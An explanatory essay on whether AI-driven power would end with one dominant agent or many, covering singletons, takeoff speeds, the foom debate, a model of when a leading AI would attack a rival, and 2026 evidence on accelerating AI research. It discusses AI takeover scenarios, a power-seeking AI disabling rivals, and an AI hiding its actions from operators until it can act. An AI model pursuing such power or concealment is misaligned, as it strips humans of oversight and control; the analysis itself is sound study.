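# One dominant AI or many: who would hold influence, and whose values would prevail, in an economy run by machines

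## What it means for AI power to be held by one agent or by many

AI systems may come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Control could then end up with a single agent, perhaps one AI or one government that commands the best AIs, or many agents could go on sharing it, as states and companies do now. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1990s about which is more likely and about whose wishes would shape the future in each case. These are separate questions, because one government can serve the values of many people and a billion machines can all work for one person.

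The standard word for the one-agent case is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can stop any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

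A singleton need not be an AI, or even a government. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code. If a code tells its followers to favour one another, and enough people adopt it and can check who else has, holdouts do better by joining. The code may then come to govern behaviour worldwide with nobody in charge. A singleton machine could be almost as hard to notice, because it might enforce only a few background rules, such as a guarantee of security, and otherwise leave people to run their own lives. In Bostrom's view, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, which are situations such as an arms race where everyone would gain if all held back but no one dares to hold back alone.

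He also says that all advanced cultures would together form a singleton if they came to accept the same values. This example fits less well, because it depends on what the values are about. Two cultures that both want the forests to survive can act as one, but two that each want to be the richest will fight, even though they hold "the same" value. The looser test in the EA Forum's entry on the term, whether humanity behaves "roughly like a coherent agent", correctly counts only the first case as a singleton.

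### The lead that would be enough

The usual explanation of how one agent could come to dominate involves a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defined as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". An agent with such an advantage might not use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have been able to force a world order on everyone else, but did not do so.

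The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two cautions. A technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might be far too weak today, and the power to destroy rivals may fall well short of the power to rule them. The second caution weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, which is still made. Scott Alexander (2025) wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that true superintelligence, if it is possible, would be a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of the online study group on Bostrom's book that Katja Grace (2014) ran, one reader doubted that early atom bombs had given the United States such an advantage. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and argued that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. His doubt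 cannot be tested, but it is reasonable, because a handful of bombs could have done terrible damage without giving Washington control of the country.

A singleton could also form without anyone first gaining a decisive strategic advantage. States could create one by agreement, even if none of them had ever been far ahead.

### One pole, a few, or billions

A unipolar outcome is a lasting state in which one agent or one unified group has the final say. A four-year monopoly on a weapon is too brief to count, however large the advantage. In a multipolar outcome, which must also last, several powerful agents share control and none can overrule all the others. Bostrom uses the terms slightly more narrowly, for superintelligent agents only. He describes a multipolar outcome as "a post-transition society with multiple competing superintelligent agencies", where the transition is from human to machine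 intelligence.

Under a singleton, nearly everything depends on what the singleton wants, so that is the main thing a forecaster needs to know. With many agents, the forecaster also needs to know how they constrain one another's choices. For example, a company that would like to pay its workers generously may go bankrupt if it does so and its competitors don't.

"Multipolar" covers two different worlds. One is an oligopoly of a few rival AIs, or of a few states and companies with an AI each. Each member can identify the others, watch them, threaten them, bargain with them, and join some of them against a leader who gets too strong, so game theory is the natural tool for studying it. The other is a vast population of AIs in which no single member makes any difference. It is better studied with economics and evolutionary theory, which focus on prices and selection and rarely need to refer to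 individuals.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described a world with many agents. They are uploads, working computer models of particular human brains, which anyone with the money and the right hardware could copy. An upload who is a contract lawyer would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Even if most uploads refused on those terms, the few who accepted could keep copying themselves until wages for contract lawyers fell to the lowest that any of them would take. Restraint by most of a population of billions therefore changes almost nothing, whereas in an oligopoly of three, one member's refusal to cut its price matters and the other two will notice. There are many degrees between these extremes, and an argument that holds at one end can fail at the other.

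### When machines do the work

In a machine economy, AI systems and robots do nearly all the work and human labour earns almost nothing. Ordinary price competition would produce this result, because once a machine can do a job as well as a person, employers have no reason to pay the person much more than the machine costs to run. Bostrom starts from the long-run split of the world's income, in which workers receive about 70 per cent as wages and owners of capital receive about 30 per cent. If machines count as capital and can fully replace human workers, the workers' share falls to practically nothing and the owners' share rises to nearly 100 per cent. Total income would also grow enormously, so even people who own a little capital could become very rich. Anyone who owns nothing would need charity or a state pension.

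*Superintelligence 17*, a later post from Grace's study group, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks smart machines will always complement human work and never replace it. He expects the people who work best with machines to grow extremely wealthy and to employ others as, in effect, personal servants. But according to the post, once a machine can do everything a human can, the human can hardly earn more than the machine costs to run. The servants Cowen describes would keep their wages only where customers specifically want a human.

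Doing work is different from having influence. Most people do their own work, decide what it is for, and work largely for their own good and their family's. But the labour, the values that direct it, and the objects of those values can also be separate. When a widow hires a lawyer to put her farm into a trust for nesting birds, the lawyer does the labour, the widow's values direct it, and the birds are what she values. In a machine economy, machines do nearly all the labour, but it remains open whose values direct them and whether human beings are among the things those values favour.

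The claim that "humans can't compete with AI" could be about human workers or human values. In the long run, human workers almost certainly can't compete. Human values might still hold their own if machines as capable as anyone else's work for them faithfully. Researchers call this faithfulness alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what the people it is meant to serve want. An agent's values are whatever its decisions ultimately aim at, selfish or idealistic, and their influence is the share of the world's resources used to serve them. If a family does no work but owns machines that faithfully manage 1 per cent of the world's resources for it, its values have 1 per cent of the influence. If the machines stop being faithful, that influence falls to zero, even though the title deeds may not change.

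### What to count

To tell a unipolar world from a multipolar one, we can count the independent sets of goals that direct the world's resources, and count the centres of power, meaning agents who can refuse each other's orders and survive. Counting AIs is a poor substitute, because the number of machines can differ from both of these numbers, just as they can differ from each other, sometimes by a factor of a million.

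Suppose a thousand companies run a million copies of one AI model, each company for its own ends. If the copies serve the companies faithfully, they pursue a thousand sets of goals. If training has given all the copies the same goal of their own, and they can recognise and rely on one another, they may pursue just one. If the developer can rewrite all the copies overnight, the developer holds the real power, even if the companies believe they control their copies.

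Copies of the same mind won't necessarily cooperate, because if each wants money for itself, they compete. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also thought an upload in a family of a million would try even harder to be different from the rest, including in its values. That last guess relies on human psychology and may not apply to AIs.

Human groups have trouble holding together. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty might then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five might do the same again, so each of the original hundred has reason to fear starting the process. An AI that really is one unified agent doesn't face this risk, and it can count as a single centre of power in a way that a conspiracy, a cabinet or a company never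 quite does.

A democratic world government would be the opposite of the million like-minded copies, because its power would be unipolar and its values plural. Billions of voters with clashing goals would take part in it, and none of its provinces could overrule it. It would have both of the powers on Bostrom's list, so it would be a singleton, and he says that a singleton "need not be monolithic". The present United Nations is far from being a singleton, since its stronger members can ignore it or veto its actions.

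Who holds influence over a project depends more on who owns or commands it than on the people or machines that carry it out. Bostrom illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its scientists answered to the military, the military to the US government, and the government to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults. If one AI were far stronger than all others and obeyed the votes of its ten million shareholders, there would be one centre of power, but the spread of influence would depend on the voting rules. Under simple majority rule, a bloc with 60 per cent of the shares could direct everything to its own ends. If the charter instead let each shareholder direct a proportional share of the resources, the minority would control the other 40 per cent.

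Rivals under an enforceable treaty are the hardest case to classify as one agent or many. *Superintelligence* says that a set of global norms can be a singleton if it includes "effective provisions for their own enforcement". The United States proposed something of the kind for nuclear weapons in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, an international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Giving up the veto was the crucial term, because a great power that kept it could break the rules and then block its own punishment. Stalin refused because he saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would easily lose any vote.

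If he had accepted, the world would have had one final authority on nuclear weapons and many authorities on taxes, land and nearly everything else. That would only partly meet Bostrom's definition, which includes control over taxation and territory. Treaties can therefore meet the definition to different degrees. A rough test is whether the strongest signatory could leave and get away with it. If it could, the world is still multipolar. If no signatory could, the treaty is the final authority on whatever it covers, even though the signatories may still want quite different things.

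### Where the question came from

Hanson's 1994 essay is an early version of the many-agents picture, with no single ruler. He guessed that scanning brains might turn out easier than designing minds, and reasoned that cheap copying would then lead to a population explosion, falling wages, and values that drift towards those of the few uploads most willing to work for little. Bostrom first published informal remarks on singletons in 2002, and in a fuller note in 2005 he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. In 2008 Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether one self-improving AI could outpace the rest of the world. Bostrom's 2014 book then gave most of its attention to the single-agent case. According to *Superintelligence 17*, that emphasis did not reflect any broader consensus, and Hanson was perhaps the most vocal proponent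 of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

In August of the same year the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, shifted attention from who rules to which goals get pursued. The first impact is growth at least ten times faster than today's. In the textbook version, a year of human effort halves the cost of the algorithms and hardware needed for some task. Once AIs do the research, the next halving takes six months and the one after that three, and since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … comes to 12, progress becomes infinite within a year. Christiano doesn't believe it would be that simple, because returns to research must diminish at some point, but he expects this to happen only very far beyond human ability. He adds that robots can build robots much faster than people can raise children, so growth would speed up even if technology stood still. The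 second impact is a fall in human wages, which he considers the most robust of the three, at least once machines can do everything people do.

The third is that human values will no longer be the only ones shaping the future. Many processes affect what the world will look like in fifty years, from asteroids to the filling of landfills, but Christiano observes that human desires are so far almost the only ones directed at a goal. Companies are a weak early exception. It would be very surprising today if PepsiCo came to control 30 per cent of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission no human cared about, because PepsiCo consists of people and the law requires those people to serve other people. Automation could weaken both constraints. An automated firm might pursue profit as an end in itself and be useful enough to society that nobody stops it.

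Supervision also gets harder as the economy grows. Christiano imagines a minority of seven billion humans managing the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers, and then seventy trillion. The ratio alone is a smaller problem than it looks. Seven trillion is a thousand workers per living person, and the head of a large retail chain has more than a million employees. He relies on layers of managers whose goals roughly match what he pays them to pursue, and machines could fill those layers too. The difficulty therefore depends more on whether the machines are aligned, and on whether Christiano is right to suspect that AIs left to act on their own will outperform those that humans manage closely.

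He also doubts that people would put up much resistance. He thinks most people don't much care whether distant resources belong to agents who share their long-term values, and that machines may be able to argue persuasively that they deserve equal moral standing. In this account, no AI seizes power or has to be ahead of the others. Christiano calls the third impact the most speculative of the three and the easiest to prevent by coordination. It is also the one he feels most strongly about, partly because he suspected that whoever holds resources soon after human-level AI arrives may shape the world for a very long time, as he wrote a few months earlier in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014). He would regret a future whose inhabitants pursue dull goals that people once gave to machines "because they were easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time".

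## Whether the first AI to improve itself could overtake all rivals

AI research is work, and an AI that is good enough at it can help design its own successor. The successor, being a better researcher, can design a better one still. This loop is recursive self-improvement, and it is the usual reason for expecting a single AI to end up with the final say. The argument needs four things to be true:

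1. When the loop gets going, one project is ahead of the others.
2. The gains compound, so that each makes the next one larger or quicker.
3. The leader's margin grows into a decisive strategic advantage before anyone catches up.
4. The leader uses the advantage to stop its rivals.

Someone will almost certainly be ahead, and improvements in technology usually compound. Compounding alone does not make the first to start dominant, since savings also compound and the first people to save did not end up with most of the money. Most of the dispute is therefore about how compounding could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, with less attention to whether the leader would then act on it.

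### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first AI to improve itself could overtake all rivals, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). They used "foom" to mean sudden, runaway self-improvement.

Yudkowsky points out that people have improved ploughs, laboratories and computers over thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that can redesign itself, he argues, would also improve the intelligence making the improvements. Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer behind the computer mouse, who hoped that his team's tools would help it build better tools. The team did not take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that a mouse makes its inventor more productive but no smarter, so every round of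 improvement still depended on the same human brains.

Yudkowsky also thought that decades of smooth growth were unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at just the right rate. Once an AI's improvements make it better at improving itself, he argued, either each improvement yields less than the last and progress stalls, or each yields more and progress keeps accelerating.

Hanson expected something more like the farming and industrial revolutions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured many people improving many technologies over decades, with each invention making others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. In such a world, most of what inventors learn spreads to others, because firms buy parts from one another, hire rivals' former employees, and take apart rivals' products. One project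 could outgrow everyone else only if its private discoveries were worth more than all those the rest of the world makes and trades. Hanson, who wrote a post titled "Dreams of Autarky", thought people habitually overrate self-sufficiency.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence is made of. Hanson thought it was largely accumulated knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. If he was right, there is no single trick for a small team to find. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about design to matter more. Language models have only partly settled the question. They need a vast stock of human writing and very expensive computing, so the leaders are large companies rather than small teams. But nobody had to enter the facts by hand, because one general training method absorbed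 them. Yudkowsky has since said that deep learning generalised earlier and faster than his arguments to Hanson had suggested.

### Would a slightly worse AI come first?

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is closer to Hanson's view. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would transform the world nearly as much. The incredibly powerful AI would then have only a small edge over many other strong machines. He also expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, before it doubles over any one-year period.

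In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with 95 per cent of the technology might have less than 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. He also argued that some effects have thresholds. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would behave well because it would still expect its operators to catch it, but one that could hide everything might act at once, before the operators had seen any smaller version of the disaster.

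Christiano had already replied to the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution selected apes for leaving descendants, not for doing science. If it had selected for science, it would probably have produced moderately useful apes before it produced humans. Companies do train their AIs to be useful, so usefulness should increase fairly steadily. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still produced, by chance, a small change to ape brains that eventually made it possible to build nuclear power stations. He concluded that such changes exist and that an AI developer might also find one by chance.

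So far, AI models have improved in many steps, most of them useful enough to sell, as Christiano expected. But world output has stayed close to its earlier growth trend, as Yudkowsky expected. If AI research becomes fully automated within a year or two, it will do so before world output has doubled within four years, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

Even if AI improves smoothly, without sudden jumps, it could improve so fast that the runner-up is left too far behind the leader to catch up.

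### What a six-month lead is worth

If two projects follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(6/d) times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | A six-month lead is worth a factor of |
|---|---|
| year | 1.4 |
| three months | 4 |
| month | 64 |
| week | about 67 million |

As long as the doubling time stays the same, a follower that remains six months behind the leader also remains behind by the same factor. If capability doubles every three months, the follower is a quarter as capable as the leader this year, next year and in ten years. Exponential growth can therefore turn a modest advantage into an overwhelming one only if the doubling time shrinks.

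Whether it shrinks depends on how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. A simple model is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability, k is a constant and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the table applies.

If p is less than 1, returns diminish. With p = ½, capability grows with the square of time. A project with a six-month head start is four times as capable as its rival at the end of its first year, but only 11 per cent more capable at the end of its tenth. Both keep improving indefinitely, while the leader's relative advantage shrinks. This holds in some form for every p between 0 and 1, so there are many more possibilities between stalled and explosive growth than Yudkowsky allowed in 2008.

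If p is greater than 1, the doubling time keeps shrinking. With p = 2, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. A leader six months ahead of its rival is 1.5 times as capable a year before the leader's date, 27 times a week before, and 183 times a day before. Christiano's textbook series of ever-quicker halvings behaves the same way. When the leader completes infinitely many halvings at the end of the year, a rival six months behind has completed only the first.

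Real returns to self-improvement must fall off before capability becomes infinite, and a rival six months behind will then catch up at the same ceiling, if it still exists. The leader's huge advantage is therefore temporary, and much depends on what it can do in the meantime. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, when its rival is still three months from doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. This is plausible, but the dates alone show only that it would have six months before it faced an equal.

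Rivals can catch up by copying the leader, although the leader can extend its lead by keeping its best AI for its own research. Even a large lead in capability does not necessarily give the leader power over its rivals. The American economy, for example, is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States still cannot disarm Russia.

### How fast the leader would have to strike

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model that leaves out capability and counts only time. It has two AIs, both seeking power. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and is able to attack or defend. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. The model, which they call Lag-Attack-Defense, has four quantities:

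- takeoff time, which is the same for both AIs;
- lag time, between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of its rival's;
- attack time, which the leader needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack;
- defence time, which the rival needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike after takeoff time plus attack time. The rival is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the leader prevails when

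attack time < lag time + defence time.

The same AI wins whether takeoff lasts one week or ten years, because a rival that improves at the same pace as the leader stays the same length of time behind. The attacker also has an advantage, since a rival that can prepare its defence exactly as fast as the leader can prepare its attack will lose because it starts later.

Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation, and calculate the probability that the inequality holds. They give no units, but the numbers can be read as days. In one case, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, so the leader has an average of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days to spare. The standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, which combine to √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. The leader would fail only if its margin fell about 17 standard deviations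 below the average, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is practically 1.

In the other case, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence still 3, so the leader is on average 12 days too late (15 + 3 − 30 = −12). The standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days combine to about 4.4 days. To succeed, the leader needs a result at least 2.75 standard deviations better than average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

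That second figure depends heavily on how certain we are of the inputs. If the averages stay the same but the lag varies by 5 days and the attack by 10, the leader's chance rises to about 14 per cent, nearly fifty times as high. It is hard to see how anyone could know to within three days how long a machine that does not yet exist would need for something nobody has done. The formula is more useful for finding which belief about timing most affects a forecast than for making the forecast.

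If attack is quicker than defence, the leader wins even with no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite security research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides put in little effort, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. A defender with enough resources can find nearly all of them, and may then have the advantage instead. Two advanced AIs would presumably both put in a great deal of effort, so the advantage attackers have today is weak evidence about who would have it then.

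#### Would it attack at all?

In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument, the leader always attacks. They then let it choose by comparing the value of winning, losing and leaving its rival alone. If a leader thinks it has a 92 per cent chance of success, and values victory at 100 and a failed attack at 0, it will attack if it values coexistence at less than 92. They expect that most leaders would, because a surviving rival can interfere with the leader's plans and may one day attack. An AI with limited aims, which could get nearly everything it wanted from its own share of resources, might value coexistence at 95 and choose not to attack. The fourth premise therefore depends on what the leader wants as well as how strong it is.

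An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has less reason to attack, because the attack is less likely to succeed and could leave it undefended if another rival strikes. Having more rivals also makes a unipolar outcome less likely, because one AI would have to beat them all. If its chance against each is 92 per cent and the contests are independent, its chance of beating five is 66 per cent and of beating ten 43 per cent. The contests may well not be independent, since AIs with similar designs would tend to share the same weaknesses.

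Several of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. Takeoff time cancels out only if both AIs need the same amount. A rival that copies the leader's methods and completes takeoff in two months less than the leader did cuts the lag by two months. In the model, every attack also either succeeds or fails completely, however much stronger one side is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if relative strength matters, the shape of the takeoff matters again, as Bostrom thought. They also rule out bargaining, arguing that a leader that has extracted concessions still gains by attacking later, though they allow that large gains from trade might lead it to keep its word.

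Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula leaves out human beings. They think a conflict between AIs and humanity would look more like a conventional war, which the formula does not fit. But an AI that had disabled its only AI rival would still have to deal with governments, their armies and whoever controls its electricity before the world became unipolar. The attack time in the formula is the time it takes to become the only powerful AI, and getting the final say over everyone could take much longer.

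### How close the race was in 2026

The lead in AI recently passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI dominated for a time. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and overtook OpenAI's. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that two companies each sped up once, about a year apart, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. OpenAI's earlier speedup was evidently not enough to keep it ahead, which fits Hanson's view that rivals soon learn what the leader knows.

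Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is reassuring only if progress continues at roughly its present pace. A four-month lead means 2.5 times the capability if capability doubles every three months, but more than 100,000 times if it doubles every week.

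There is good evidence that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining the company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, on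 a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he also lists reasons why it might not happen.

Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it adopted a new training method that OpenAI had already used in 2024. OpenAI's speed-up that year looked much the same, and AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. A one-off gain from a new training method would not keep compounding.

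A similar disagreement followed when OpenAI published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that solving the problem let it benefit all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power. If so, part of the acceleration is catch-up, and it would be a mistake to assume the faster rate will continue for several more years.

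Neither series alone can show whether the loop would keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second may be the weak point, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would not make a million times the progress. Davidson thinks the doubling of speed so far rules out the strictest versions of this worry, but a chip shortage could still slow progress later. In the equation above, a shortage would lower p, perhaps to less than 1, and a growing lead would start to shrink.

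If all the leading companies speed up together, the leader may remain the same number of days ahead, but each day of that lead will represent more progress.

### Models the public has not seen

Comparisons of released models depend on what companies have chosen to sell, and when. If one company releases each model as soon as it is ready and another waits six months, the second is six months ahead when their released models are equally good. If the second company's released models are worse, it is behind by less than it appears, or is actually ahead. Companies with similar released models may therefore have unreleased models that differ widely. A company whose best model was speeding up its own research would have a reason not to release it, though it would lose revenue.

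Some internal information does become public, but usually late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This finding became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it described. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

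The published loss figures are at best a partial remedy, because loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and reward. Kaplan (2026) warned of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he released Anthropic's loss curve. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A competitor who knew only the loss would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

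The companies plainly believe that secrecy gives them some advantage. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That suggests Anthropic knows things that its rivals don't know but could quickly use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly worried that publishing the loss data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged shared safety measures to be more urgent. He and Kaplan want companies to be able to agree on when to slow down, which requires knowing roughly how far along each one is. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, where agreements are impossible, the same knowledge makes the leader more likely to attack.

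## Whether a leading country or company could win by economic growth alone

A country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing until its economy dwarfed every other. Tom Davidson makes a tentative case for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He sees it as a way a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without breaking any international norms.

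A leading country or company can't win by economic growth alone while it and its rivals grow at the same steady rate, because the ratio between their economies stays fixed. The same is true of AI projects with the same constant doubling time. The ratio rises only if the larger economy grows faster, which Davidson thinks could happen after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails.

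His equation for accelerating growth is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. This is the earlier feedback model with p = 2, applied to output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 8 and 1. The larger starts out growing at 8 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent.

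| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.11 | 36 |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 |

In the equation, the larger economy becomes infinite halfway through year 13, but the argument depends only on growth accelerating for long enough. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both economies follow the same path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

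### Trade and the threshold of half

The equation treats each economy as self-contained, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with one another, their 75 per cent would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to cut off the rest and still grow faster.

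The leader might not have to cut off trade with its rivals. Since it would win without a deal, it could refuse any trade that didn't keep it ahead. A country with a quarter of world output can't threaten to do that, and Davidson points out that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

Davidson's precedent for a country reaching half of world output is Britain, whose share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio also rose eightfold, the United States would have about 73 per cent of the total, and the same calculation gives China two thirds. One country's rise over four centuries from a very small base is weak evidence for either projection. The United States and the allies on Davidson's list (the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already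 have about 50.5 per cent, but they would lose their majority if Australia left.

A bare majority of total output may also not be enough if technology reaches its limits early. By Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 50.5 per cent must grow about 4,900-fold to produce 99 per cent, and after growing a hundredfold it would have only 75 per cent. A country that starts with 73 per cent needs to grow only 59-fold to reach 99 per cent.

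### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. Davidson accepts that ending trade suddenly would do great economic damage, and considers a case in which it cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and would go on to outgrow the others. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. If the economy is going to double every year, or even every week, a short period of slower growth might seem worth accepting for lasting dominance.

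That reply depends on everyone losing about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses only half of its own. Each side is left with 20 per cent of the original total, so the leader no longer has a majority.

It isn't obvious whether China or the United States would lose more if trade between them ended. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with the G7 countries and their partners in each industry that AI relies on. They judge China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They judge the G7 group dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services, and the two sides level in AI models. In semiconductors, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to supply shocks at 2.7 times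 that of the United States. China would therefore lose more from an end to trade in chips, though the United States might lose more if trade in minerals ended.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that others can copy the leader's new technology, which is usually easier than discovering it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. In AI, OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train their models on the output of any AI that is for sale, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

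The leader's government could ban such sales, but its companies would want to make them. AGI would be worth most where it could direct workers and machines, and most of both are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AIs show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots then build more robots there. If several American companies compete to sell the AI, the Germans may keep most of the profit. A single American seller might take most of it, but the new industry would still be in Germany.

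Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies might make that effort against authoritarian countries by extending their current controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make such an effort, using obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, thinks copying would do much less to stop a leader from pulling ahead. Suppose AI makes progress in one country 100 times faster. Foreign engineers might still need six months to buy a new product, take it apart and learn to make it. By then the leader would have made 50 years' worth of ordinary progress, and the copy would be obsolete. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AIs would hold the important secrets and there would be no human staff for spies to recruit.

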